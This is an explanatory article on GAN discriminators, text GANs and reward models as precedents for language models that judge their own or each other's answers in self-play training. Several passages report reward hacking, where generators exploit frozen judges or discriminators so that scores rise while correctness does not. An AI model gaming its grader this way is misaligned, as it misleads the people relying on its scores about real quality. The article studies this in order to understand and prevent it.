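# GAN discriminators and text GANs as a precedent for language models that referee self-play

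## Generators, discriminators and language-model referees

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces examples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives real pictures mixed with the generator's and learns to tell them apart, and the generator learns from its verdicts. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It became very successful with images, but text was harder. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) noted in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* that earlier language GANs had not improved on ordinary language-model training.

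Language models have since been trained in a similar way. A language model writes answers, a language model (often the same one) grades them, and the grades are used to train the writer. The discriminator and the grader are both learned referees, meaning trained models whose scores serve as the training signal. With a learned referee, researchers don't have to define what makes a picture or an answer good. But training pushes the generator toward whatever the referee scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

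### How a language model learns from text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "the" as the first word, 0.01 to "cat" after "the", and 0.2 to "sat" after "the cat", then the probability of "the cat sat" is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001. The model generates text by drawing a token from its probabilities, appending it, and repeating.

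Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the training text as probable as possible, in practice by maximizing the average of log p(x) over that text. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token contributes its own term to the update. The human text supplies the correct next word, so training doesn't involve a referee. For example, if the next word is "sat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the update raises that probability.

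The method has a known weakness called exposure bias. During training the model always continues a real passage, but when it generates text it continues its own writing, including any errors. A GAN's generator learns from its own samples, which was one reason to try GANs on text.

### The GAN game

The generator G takes random noise z and turns it into an example G(z). The discriminator D takes an example x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police. Formally they play for a single quantity V:

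$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D gives real examples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives fakes a low one. Neither term can exceed zero. A discriminator that outputs 0.9 on real examples and 0.1 on fakes reaches V ≈ −0.21. One that cannot distinguish them and outputs 0.5 on everything reaches V ≈ −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for models of unlimited capacity, this is the lowest value the generator can achieve against the best possible discriminator, and that it does so only when it reproduces the data distribution exactly.

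Whatever the discriminator gains in this version the generator loses, which makes it a zero-sum, or minimax, game. The inner maximization picks the best discriminator for a given generator, and the outer minimization picks the generator that does best against it. Training the discriminator to completion at every step would cost too much and would overfit a finite dataset, so the actual algorithm alternates:

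1. Draw a batch of noise samples and run them through G to get fakes. Draw an equally large batch of real examples.
2. Move D's parameters one step in the direction that raises V on these two batches.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 k times. (Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice.)
4. Draw fresh noise and move G's parameters one step in the direction that lowers log(1 − D(G(z))).
5. Return to step 1.

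*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the minimax version of the GAN game as mostly of theoretical interest. Goodfellow and colleagues had already recommended a different step 4 for practical use, in which G maximizes log D(G(z)). This version has the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients early in training, when D can confidently reject nearly everything G produces.

The program that assembles the batches labels each example by its source, either the dataset or G, so the discriminator's labels are correct and nobody has to add them by hand. The generator never receives a real example as input. It learns about faces only from the gradient that passes back through the discriminator.

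### Rewards learned from human comparisons

A GAN discriminator classifies outputs as real or generated, but people often want to know whether an output is good. Reinforcement learning can train a generator on that judgment. The generator, called the policy, produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to favor outputs that earn more. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that learns the reward from people's choices. People compared pairs of short stretches of behavior, a neural network was fitted to their choices, and the policy trained on the network's predictions. All three processes ran at the same time.

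Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a pretrained language model. Labelers picked the best of four texts, a reward model r learned to score the chosen one highest, and the policy π then trained on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and ρ the language model that π started from. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A response that π has made ten times likelier than ρ did costs about 2.3β. The penalty keeps some variety in the output, and it keeps π near the kind of text on which r had been fitted. In the experiments on style it did a third job, since the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. The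 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this objective, on the ground that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

The best-known application is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, gathered rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to them and optimized the policy against it. Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

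Researchers usually freeze the reward model before the policy starts training. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons as the policy changed and refitting the reward model at intervals. Labelers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time on one summarization dataset, but refitting made no real difference on the style tasks.

### A language model that grades its own answers

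Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and a language model can produce a grade on request. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went all the way and let a single model write the answers and grade them. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. The gradings were machine-written, but the researchers kept only those whose order agreed with human rankings. Then came the loop:

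1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and the grades are averages.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers form a pair. Pairs with equal grades drop out.
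5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The result is the next model, which writes and grades in the next round.

Over three iterations, counting the initial fine-tuning as the first, the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. The leaderboard uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model also became somewhat better at grading, with its agreement with human rankings of pairs rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. The improvement in grading is the more interesting result, because a frozen reward model cannot improve during training.

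The win rates are uncertain evidence of improvement, though, because a language model awarded them and the average answer had grown to 2.3 times its first-iteration length. Length and estimated quality are known to be correlated in this setting. Between the first and third iterations, GPT-4's grades for math, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of ten, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with checkable answers, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. However, Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their preferences followed the same pattern as GPT-4's. The models therefore probably did get better at following instructions. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop can end in reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

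The self-rewarding loop is "self-play" only in a broad sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the term for training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise counts the tasks in the self-rewarding loop as human-designed. Newer systems also have models write the tasks. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers. The Solver gets more reward when its answers score well, and the Challenger gets more when they score badly.

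### Three referees side by side

| | Discriminator | Frozen reward model | Self-play judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | An example, real or generated, with no mark of its origin | A prompt and a response | A question and an answer, usually with no correct answer to compare |
| Where its labels come from | The origin of each example, which the training program knows | Human comparisons from before the policy's training | Mostly a language model's own verdicts, sometimes after a small human-made seed |
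| Whether it changes during training | Yes, in alternation with the generator | No | Depends on the system; in the self-rewarding loop it changes every round, because judge and generator are one model |
| What the generator gains by satisfying it | Output that is harder to tell from the data | Output the labelers would probably have preferred, if it resembles what they compared | Output that a language model rates highly |

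The columns overlap more than they appear to. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that learned to tell the two models' answers apart. They point out that, in reinforcement-learning terms, this discriminator is a reward model that keeps updating. When they froze it, the small model was hacking the reward after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The labels came from the same kind of source in both runs, so correct labels don't prevent reward hacking once the generator's answers have moved away from the labelled examples.

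GANs fail in several well-known ways. The discriminator can become so accurate that its score no longer gives the generator a useful gradient. The generator can settle on a few kinds of output, which is called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in the first GAN paper, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". The two networks can also cycle, each adjusting to the other without converging. Finally, the generator can find outputs that score well for reasons unrelated to their quality.

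Some of these problems come from having a learned referee at all, and anyone who trains a language model against a judge should expect them. Others may depend on details of GANs that self-play mostly lacks, such as a generator that starts from random parameters or a discriminator that retrains at every step. In self-play, the judge can also be wrong about which answer is better, a problem GANs don't have because the labels that train a discriminator only record where each example came from, which is always known.

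### From 2014 to 2026

- **2014.** Goodfellow and colleagues publish the GAN and test it on small images: handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects.
- **2016.** Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carry the set-up over to behavior, so that an agent learns to act like an expert from demonstrations, with no reward given in advance.
- **2017–2022.** Reward models fitted to human comparisons move from simulated environments to GPT-2 and then to InstructGPT. Language GANs, over much the same years, rely on maximum likelihood for most of their quality.
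- **2024.** Yuan and colleagues merge the generator and the judge.
- **2025.** Chi and colleagues bring the discriminator back, with a stronger model's answers in the place of real data.
- **January 2026.** *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory of the self-rewarding loop. Its reward is the log-probability that the current model already gives an answer, a much simpler thing than a written grade.
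- **July 2026.** Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trains a model on its own verdicts on math answers, with written-out reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepts climbs from 0.72 to 0.94, and the share that are correct stays near 0.20. In the same month Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply a discriminator's score by the result of an automatic check. On bug fixing, where the check is a set of unit tests, accuracy goes from 50% to 65% and the edits stay about as small as a human programmer's.
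- **August 2026.** Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge puts a ceiling on self-play, since the Solver stops learning once it has exhausted the distinctions the judge can make. They retrain the judge each round on pairs whose order they fix beforehand from how each answer came about. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, for example, because only the Solver trains to answer well. Their system keeps improving for at least ten rounds, against two for the systems they compare it with. The labels come from an answer's origin, as a discriminator's do, but a GAN's label says only where an example came from, and these have to assume that the origin makes the answer better.

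## What a discriminator's score means

A discriminator learns only to tell whether an example came from the data or the generator. Its score, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how common a sentence is in the data compared with the generator's current output, not how good the sentence is. A good sentence gets a low score if the generator writes it much more often than it appears in the data.

### The optimal discriminator

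Let p(x) be the probability of an example x in the real data and q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The GAN objective V is then a sum over all possible examples:

$$V(D,q) = \sum_x \big[\, p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]$$

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose D(x) separately for each x, so it can maximize each term on its own. The derivative of a term is p/D − q/(1 − D), and setting this to zero gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues proved for the best discriminator against a fixed generator:

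$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Take a language with only three sentences, A, B and C:

| Sentence | Data p | Generator q | Ratio p/q | Best score D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

Counting gives the same scores. Among 1,000 real and 1,000 generated sentences, A appears about 500 times as real and 700 times as generated, so the chance that a given A is real is 500/1,200, or 0.42.

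The generator's own sentences score 0.48 on average. A scores below that and B and C score above it, so training pushes the generator to write A less often and B and C more often. This is the right correction, even though A is the most common sentence in the data.

The score and the ratio p/q carry the same information, since p/q = D*/(1 − D*). *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* treats estimating this ratio as what sets GANs apart from other generative models. On this view, the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, because it gives the generator an estimate of where generated samples differ from the data.

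### The distance that the generator minimizes

Substituting D* into V shows what the generator is minimizing. This takes the exact definition of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now let m be the average of p and q. Then D* = p/2m and 1 − D* = q/2m. Each of the two logarithms contributes a −log 2, which leaves

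$$V(D^*,q) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two KL terms. It treats p and q symmetrically and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. In the example, m is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the KL terms are 0.021 and 0.023, and the divergence is about 0.022 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). V is −1.342, slightly above its minimum of −log 4, or −1.386.

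All of this assumes the best possible discriminator. Any other discriminator gives a smaller V, so in practice the generator minimizes a lower bound on the divergence. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) therefore concludes that the discriminator should stay close to its optimum. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for all three sentences would put V at its minimum and make the generator look perfect. However, training the discriminator very well can make its gradient vanish.

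### Why the score is not a grade

Suppose that the generator overcorrects and its probabilities become (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). The best discriminator then gives the same three sentences different scores:

| Sentence | First generator (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Second generator (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | Generator that matches the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

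Sentence A's score rises from 0.42 to 0.56 although neither the sentence nor the data changes. Scores from different rounds therefore aren't comparable, and a high score only means that the current generator should produce that sentence slightly more often. A generator trained to completion against the scores in the first column would write only C, and an updated discriminator would then lower C's score to 0.17.

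Against the best discriminator, the generator's average score is at most one half, and it reaches one half only by matching the data exactly. Every sentence then scores the same, so the generator can't raise its score by changing what it writes. When a language-model judge grades answers out of five instead, a generator that matches the data can still raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge grades highly, whether or not human writers write that way.

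*GLARE* (2026) makes the same point about a discriminator that is a language model. Its generator reads the start of a real meeting's transcript and writes a continuation. The discriminator learns to score the real continuation above several written by the current generator. Huang, Tan and colleagues warn that this score is not "a calibrated, policy-independent measure of response quality", and they don't claim that their loss, which ranks several candidates at once, corresponds to any divergence.

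When Huang and colleagues froze the discriminator, the generator's continuations eventually scored far above the real ones and training collapsed. When they kept retraining the discriminator, real and generated continuations stayed close in score. They point out that close scores don't prove the continuations are good, so they also asked people to compare continuations. People preferred the trained generator's continuations to those of the model it started from in 69% of comparisons for human-likeness and 62% for usefulness. They preferred them to the real continuations in only 17% and 28% of comparisons, respectively.

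There is also direct evidence that telling real from generated answers is a different skill from ranking generated ones. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trained discriminators to tell answers by GPT-5.1, the expert, from answers by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The discriminators saw eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Given a random answer from each model, they scored the expert's higher 83% of the time when the answers were written for adults and 91% when they were written for children.

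Wiliński and colleagues then had the same discriminators choose the best of 16 answers by the smaller model. A language-model judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 54% of untied comparisons for adults, which is within the range of chance, and 63% for children. As Wiliński and colleagues suggest, part of the gap probably arises because the 16 answers are much alike. A discriminator is also not trained to compare two generated answers, since both carry the same label.

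### How the loss selects a divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from the particular logarithms in V, and other losses lead to other distances. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, worked this out for a whole family called the f-divergences:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so examples that are equally likely under both distributions add nothing. To train on a given divergence, the researcher replaces D with a network T, whose output need not be a probability, and trains T to maximize its average on real data minus the average of f\*(T) on generated data, where f\* is the convex conjugate of f. The best T is the slope of f at the ratio p/q, so training the discriminator still amounts to estimating that ratio for every member of the family. The choice of f determines how the ratio affects the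 generator's loss.

The formulas of Nowozin and colleagues give these rewards for the first generator in the example, leaving out constants:

| Divergence | Generator's reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | p/q | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| KL(q‖p) | log(p/q) | −0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log(1 − D*) | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.10 |

All three rewards rank C above B above A, but they differ at the extremes. If a sentence is 100 times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the first reward is 100 and the second is only 4.6. If it's 100 times as common in the generator's output, the first reward is 0.01, a small penalty given that the average is 1, while the second is −4.6. The Jensen–Shannon reward is mild in both cases, at 4.6 and 0.01. Using the plain score D as the reward, as Damani and colleagues do, gives another member of the family.

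### Covering modes and seeking them

KL(p‖q) mainly penalizes the generator for missing things in the data. Maximum likelihood training minimizes KL(p‖q), because the only part that depends on the generator is the average of −log q(x) over the data. KL(q‖p) mainly penalizes the generator for producing things that aren't in the data.

The difference matters most when the generator is too limited to match the data. For example, the data might be almost equal parts letters and jokes, with 1% muddled mixtures of the two. One limited generator writes 30% letters, 30% jokes and 40% mixtures. Another writes 98% letters, 1% jokes and 1% mixtures.

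| | Generator that covers both kinds | Generator that sticks to letters |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| KL(q‖p) | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The first generator scores better under maximum likelihood despite its muddled output, which is why KL(p‖q) is called mode-covering. A mode is a peak of the distribution, here letters or jokes. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), is called mode-seeking, and the second generator scores better under it by writing clean text with almost no jokes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls between the two, and in this case the first generator scores slightly better under it.

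Nowozin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted a single bell curve to data drawn from a mixture of several. The best fit under KL(p‖q) had a standard deviation of 1.83 and covered more of the mixture than the best fits under Jensen–Shannon (1.75) and KL(q‖p) (1.63).

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* attributes the missing modes in GAN output to the training procedure rather than the choice of divergence. Many researchers, Goodfellow among them, first believed that GANs produce sharp but repetitive output because their divergence leans toward seeking modes. The tutorial gives two reasons to doubt this. GANs that train on KL(p‖q) still produce sharp samples from a small number of modes. And a generator that minimizes KL(q‖p) should still cover as many modes as its capacity allows, while real GANs often cover fewer.

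### Maximum likelihood as a reward

The first row of the table of rewards has a surprising consequence: a generator that learns by reinforcement from the reward p/q is doing maximum likelihood training. A policy gradient, the standard way to train on a reward that can't be differentiated, averages the reward times the gradient of log q over the generator's own samples. With p/q as the reward, holding the ratio fixed while taking the gradient, the q's cancel:

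$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\nabla\log q(x)\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\log q(x) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the maximum likelihood gradient, so weighting the generator's own samples by the reward lets them substitute for human text. In the three-sentence language, 1,000 samples from the first generator contain about 700 As, 200 Bs and 100 Cs. Multiplying these counts by the rewards 0.71, 1.5 and 2 gives about 500, 300 and 200, which match the proportions in the data.

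Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a text GAN on this identity, using D/(1 − D) to estimate the ratio. They showed that even with an imperfect discriminator, the update moves the generator closer to the data, given enough samples, if the discriminator's score for every example lies between 0.5 and the optimal value.

However, the identity only holds on average, and individual estimates can be very noisy. If the generator gives a human sentence a probability of one in a billion, it will have to write about a billion sentences before it produces that one and receives an enormous reward. Ordinary maximum likelihood training takes the sentence directly from the dataset. Che and colleagues noted that the ratio becomes very large where D is close to 1, and they rescaled the rewards within each batch to limit their size.

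So a GAN with this reward and a perfect discriminator would be a noisier way to do what language models already do. A text GAN can beat maximum likelihood only by using a different divergence or by benefiting from the discriminator's imperfection. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped for the second, suggesting that a learned discriminator might generalize to sentences outside the training data and so give the generator a smoother signal than the data alone.

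The logarithm of the ratio has a related use with a frozen discriminator. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, trained a discriminator to separate real images from those of a fixed starting model q₀, then used log(D/(1 − D)), an estimate of log(p/q₀), as the reward. They added a KL penalty for moving away from q₀. For a reward r and a penalty of weight β, the best possible generator is proportional to

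$$q_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

With r = log(p/q₀) and β = 1, this is exactly p. The score and the penalty are both measured relative to q₀, and together they define a fixed target. The target depends on β. In the three-sentence example, halving β gives a best generator of about (0.30, 0.37, 0.33), which produces C much more often than it appears in the data.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues limited their discriminator to features from a pretrained image model, so that it couldn't separate the two sources by irrelevant artifacts. On one image generator, the method cut the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, from 9.38 to 2.62.

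### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in robotics and control arrived at the same mathematics while trying to train agents from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, is maximum likelihood training on the expert's actions. It suffers from a form of exposure bias, because a small mistake can put the agent in a situation the expert never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a cost function under which the expert's behavior is the best available, then trains an agent to minimize that cost. This handles whole sequences of actions better, but many versions are slow because every revision of the cost function requires another round of reinforcement learning.

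Ho and Ermon found a shortcut. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces an agent that takes each action in each state about as often as the expert does. The restrictions on the cost function determine how to measure "about". With a suitable choice the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), therefore alternates between two steps:

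1. Run the current agent and update a discriminator to tell its state–action pairs from the expert's.
2. Update the agent by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the cost, and limit how far it can move in one step.

In a simulation of a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simpler reaching task, and it needs no practice in the environment, whereas GAIL needs a lot.

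GAIL's discriminator is only a guide to the agent's next step, and the researcher discards it at the end. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to get a lasting cost function out of a GAN. Their method requires a generator whose probabilities q(x) are computable, as a language model's are. The discriminator then doesn't have to learn q and can take it as given:

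$$D(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{\tilde p(x) + q(x)}, \qquad \tilde p(x) = \frac{e^{-c(x)}}{Z}$$

The discriminator learns only the cost c and the constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. The discriminator is optimal when p̃ equals p, whatever the generator does. Finn and colleagues proved that training this GAN is equivalent to an established form of inverse reinforcement learning, and they expected the fixed target to make training more stable.

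In the three-sentence language, with Z = 1, the costs would settle at 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C against any generator. A has the lowest cost, although it had the worst score against the first generator. The cost measures how common a sentence is in the data, while the ordinary score measures how far the generator's frequency for that sentence differs from the data's. Both measure quality only to the extent that people write good sentences more often than bad ones. A generator that only minimized the cost would write A every time, so the generator's loss also includes a reward for variety. The two parts add up to KL(q‖p), the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence.

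Finn and colleagues saw a reason to keep the discriminator even when q(x) is computable and one could simply maximize the likelihood. With maximum likelihood, they argued, a generator without enough capacity would spread its probability over nonsense between the modes, whereas adversarial training would give up some variety to avoid this. Their evidence came from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, not from text.

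Experiments by Wiliński and colleagues give the idea some support for modern language models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 expert answers by maximum likelihood, and it then beat its original version in 79% of untied comparisons. Further reinforcement learning on another model's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered that to 74%. When they instead used the score of a discriminator that had those same ratings among its features, the figure rose to 86%. The discriminator rewarded answers for resembling the expert's, which didn't have the highest possible ratings on everything.

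## How a discriminator's score trains a text generator

A discriminator's score can train a generator only if the training method can convert it into a change in the generator's parameters. Image GANs do this with the chain rule, which fails for text because a language model samples discrete words. Most text GANs from 2016 to 2019 used policy gradients instead, the same family of methods now used to train language models on a judge's scores.

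### Why sampled words block the gradient

An image generator computes each pixel from the noise with a smooth formula. If one of its parameters θ increases slightly, every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, and the discriminator's score changes slightly in turn. The chain rule adds up these effects over the pixels x₁, x₂ and so on:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial \theta}$$

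One backward pass through both networks therefore gives the direction in which to move every parameter.

A language model's probabilities also change smoothly with its parameters, but the model then draws a word from them. Suppose that an update raises the probability of "sat" after "the cat" from 0.20 to 0.21. Most random draws still produce the same word as before, and the rest produce a different one. Because the output doesn't change gradually, ∂x/∂θ is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The other factor, ∂D/∂x, isn't much help either. It describes how the discriminator's score would respond to a small change in the word, such as moving "sat" a hundredth of the way towards "slept", but the vocabulary probably has no word there, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN*.

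### Learning from the score alone

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992, doesn't need a gradient from the discriminator. The generator writes a sentence x and receives a score R(x). The goal is to raise the average score, and since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \sum_x R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

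Sampling sentences gives an estimate of this average. The update raises each sample's log-probability in proportion to its score. R can be any function that returns a number, including a language-model judge or a set of unit tests.

The drawback of REINFORCE is that its gradient estimates have high variance. An image generator receives a gradient for every pixel, but a text generator trained with REINFORCE receives only one score for a whole sentence. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, noted that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample, which makes the method slow to converge.

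The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average score, and use R(x) − b in place of R(x). For example, let a generator choose between "sat", with probability 0.2, and "slept", with probability 0.8. The discriminator scores the sentence 0.9 with "sat" and 0.8 with "slept". The generator's only parameter is the log-odds of "sat", and these are the gradient estimates from a single sample:

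| | If it samples "sat" | If it samples "slept" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.72 | −0.16 | 0.016 | 0.35 |
| Baseline of 0.82, the average score | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The baseline leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because ∇log p averages to zero over the generator's samples. But it reduces the number of samples needed to make the typical error as small as the gradient itself from about 480 to two or three.

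### SeqGAN

SeqGAN was, to its developers' knowledge, the first GAN to generate sequences of discrete tokens. Its generator was a small recurrent network, which reads and writes one token at a time. Training went as follows:

1. Train the generator on real text by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample fake sentences from it, and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Sample a new sentence from the generator.
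4. For each position t, keep the first t words and let the generator finish the sentence N times. The average of the discriminator's scores for these N completions is the value of word t. For the last word, use the score of the sentence itself.
5. Raise the log-probability of each word in proportion to its value.
6. After a set number of generator updates, sample new fakes, mix them with an equal number of real sentences and train the discriminator again. Return to step 3.

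In symbols, the value in step 4 is

$$Q(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y_1,\dots,y_t,\;\tilde y^{\,n}_{t+1},\dots,\tilde y^{\,n}_{T}\big)$$

where the words with a tilde come from the n-th completion.

The completions deal with credit assignment, the problem of working out which words earned the score. Suppose the generator writes "The cat drank gravel" and the discriminator scores it 0.1. Three of the four words are fine, but a single score for the sentence would treat them all alike. Completing each prefix might give these values:

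| Prefix | A typical completion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The | The dog ran home | 0.5 |
| The cat | The cat slept well | 0.5 |
| The cat drank | The cat drank milk | 0.6 |
| The cat drank gravel | (already complete) | 0.1 |

The value drops at "gravel", so that is the bad word. Yu and colleagues' published update has no baseline, so it still pushes the probability of "gravel" up slightly, but it pushes "drank" up six times as hard. With a baseline of 0.4, it would push "gravel" down.

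Scoring completions of every prefix takes a lot of computation. With 20-word sentences and ten completions per prefix, the discriminator has to score 191 sentences for each one the generator trains on.

Training was also sensitive to the balance between the two networks. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator after every pass of generator training. Step 1 also had to run long enough. After only 20 epochs of maximum likelihood training, the generator still wrote almost at random, so the discriminator confidently rejected everything and nearly every word received the same low value. Adversarial training was then slow and unstable.

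Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator with BLEU, a fixed formula that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. They tested both rewards on artificial sentences written by a randomly initialized network, which could then compute the probability of anything the trained generators wrote. In this artificial setting, the learned discriminator worked better than the fixed formula, with an average negative log-likelihood of 8.74 against 8.95 (lower is better).

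### What the successors changed

Over the next year and a half, researchers kept the policy gradient and tried to get more information out of the discriminator.

MaliGAN, by Che and colleagues, weights each generated sample by D/(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score, and makes that weight relative to the rest of the batch. If a batch has two sentences with scores of 0.001 and 0.002, the raw rewards are both close to zero and the generator learns almost nothing from them. MaliGAN divides each weight by the batch total, which gives about 0.33 and 0.67, and then subtracts a baseline. In the fuller version, the generator writes several continuations of the same real opening, and the weights are relative to that group. The opening gets shorter as training goes on.

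*Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced RankGAN, which replaced the real-or-fake classification with a ranking. Its ranker learned to place human sentences above generated ones based on their similarity to a human-written reference. A generated sentence earned more reward the higher it ranked among human ones. RankGAN completed partial sentences the same way SeqGAN did.

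*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes LeakGAN, which gave the generator access to the discriminator's internal features. At every word, one part of the generator took the features for the sentence so far and set a direction in which they should move, and another part chose a word to match that direction. Guo and colleagues also replaced raw rewards with ranks within the batch, and ran one epoch of maximum likelihood training after every 15 adversarial epochs to keep the generator from drifting too far.

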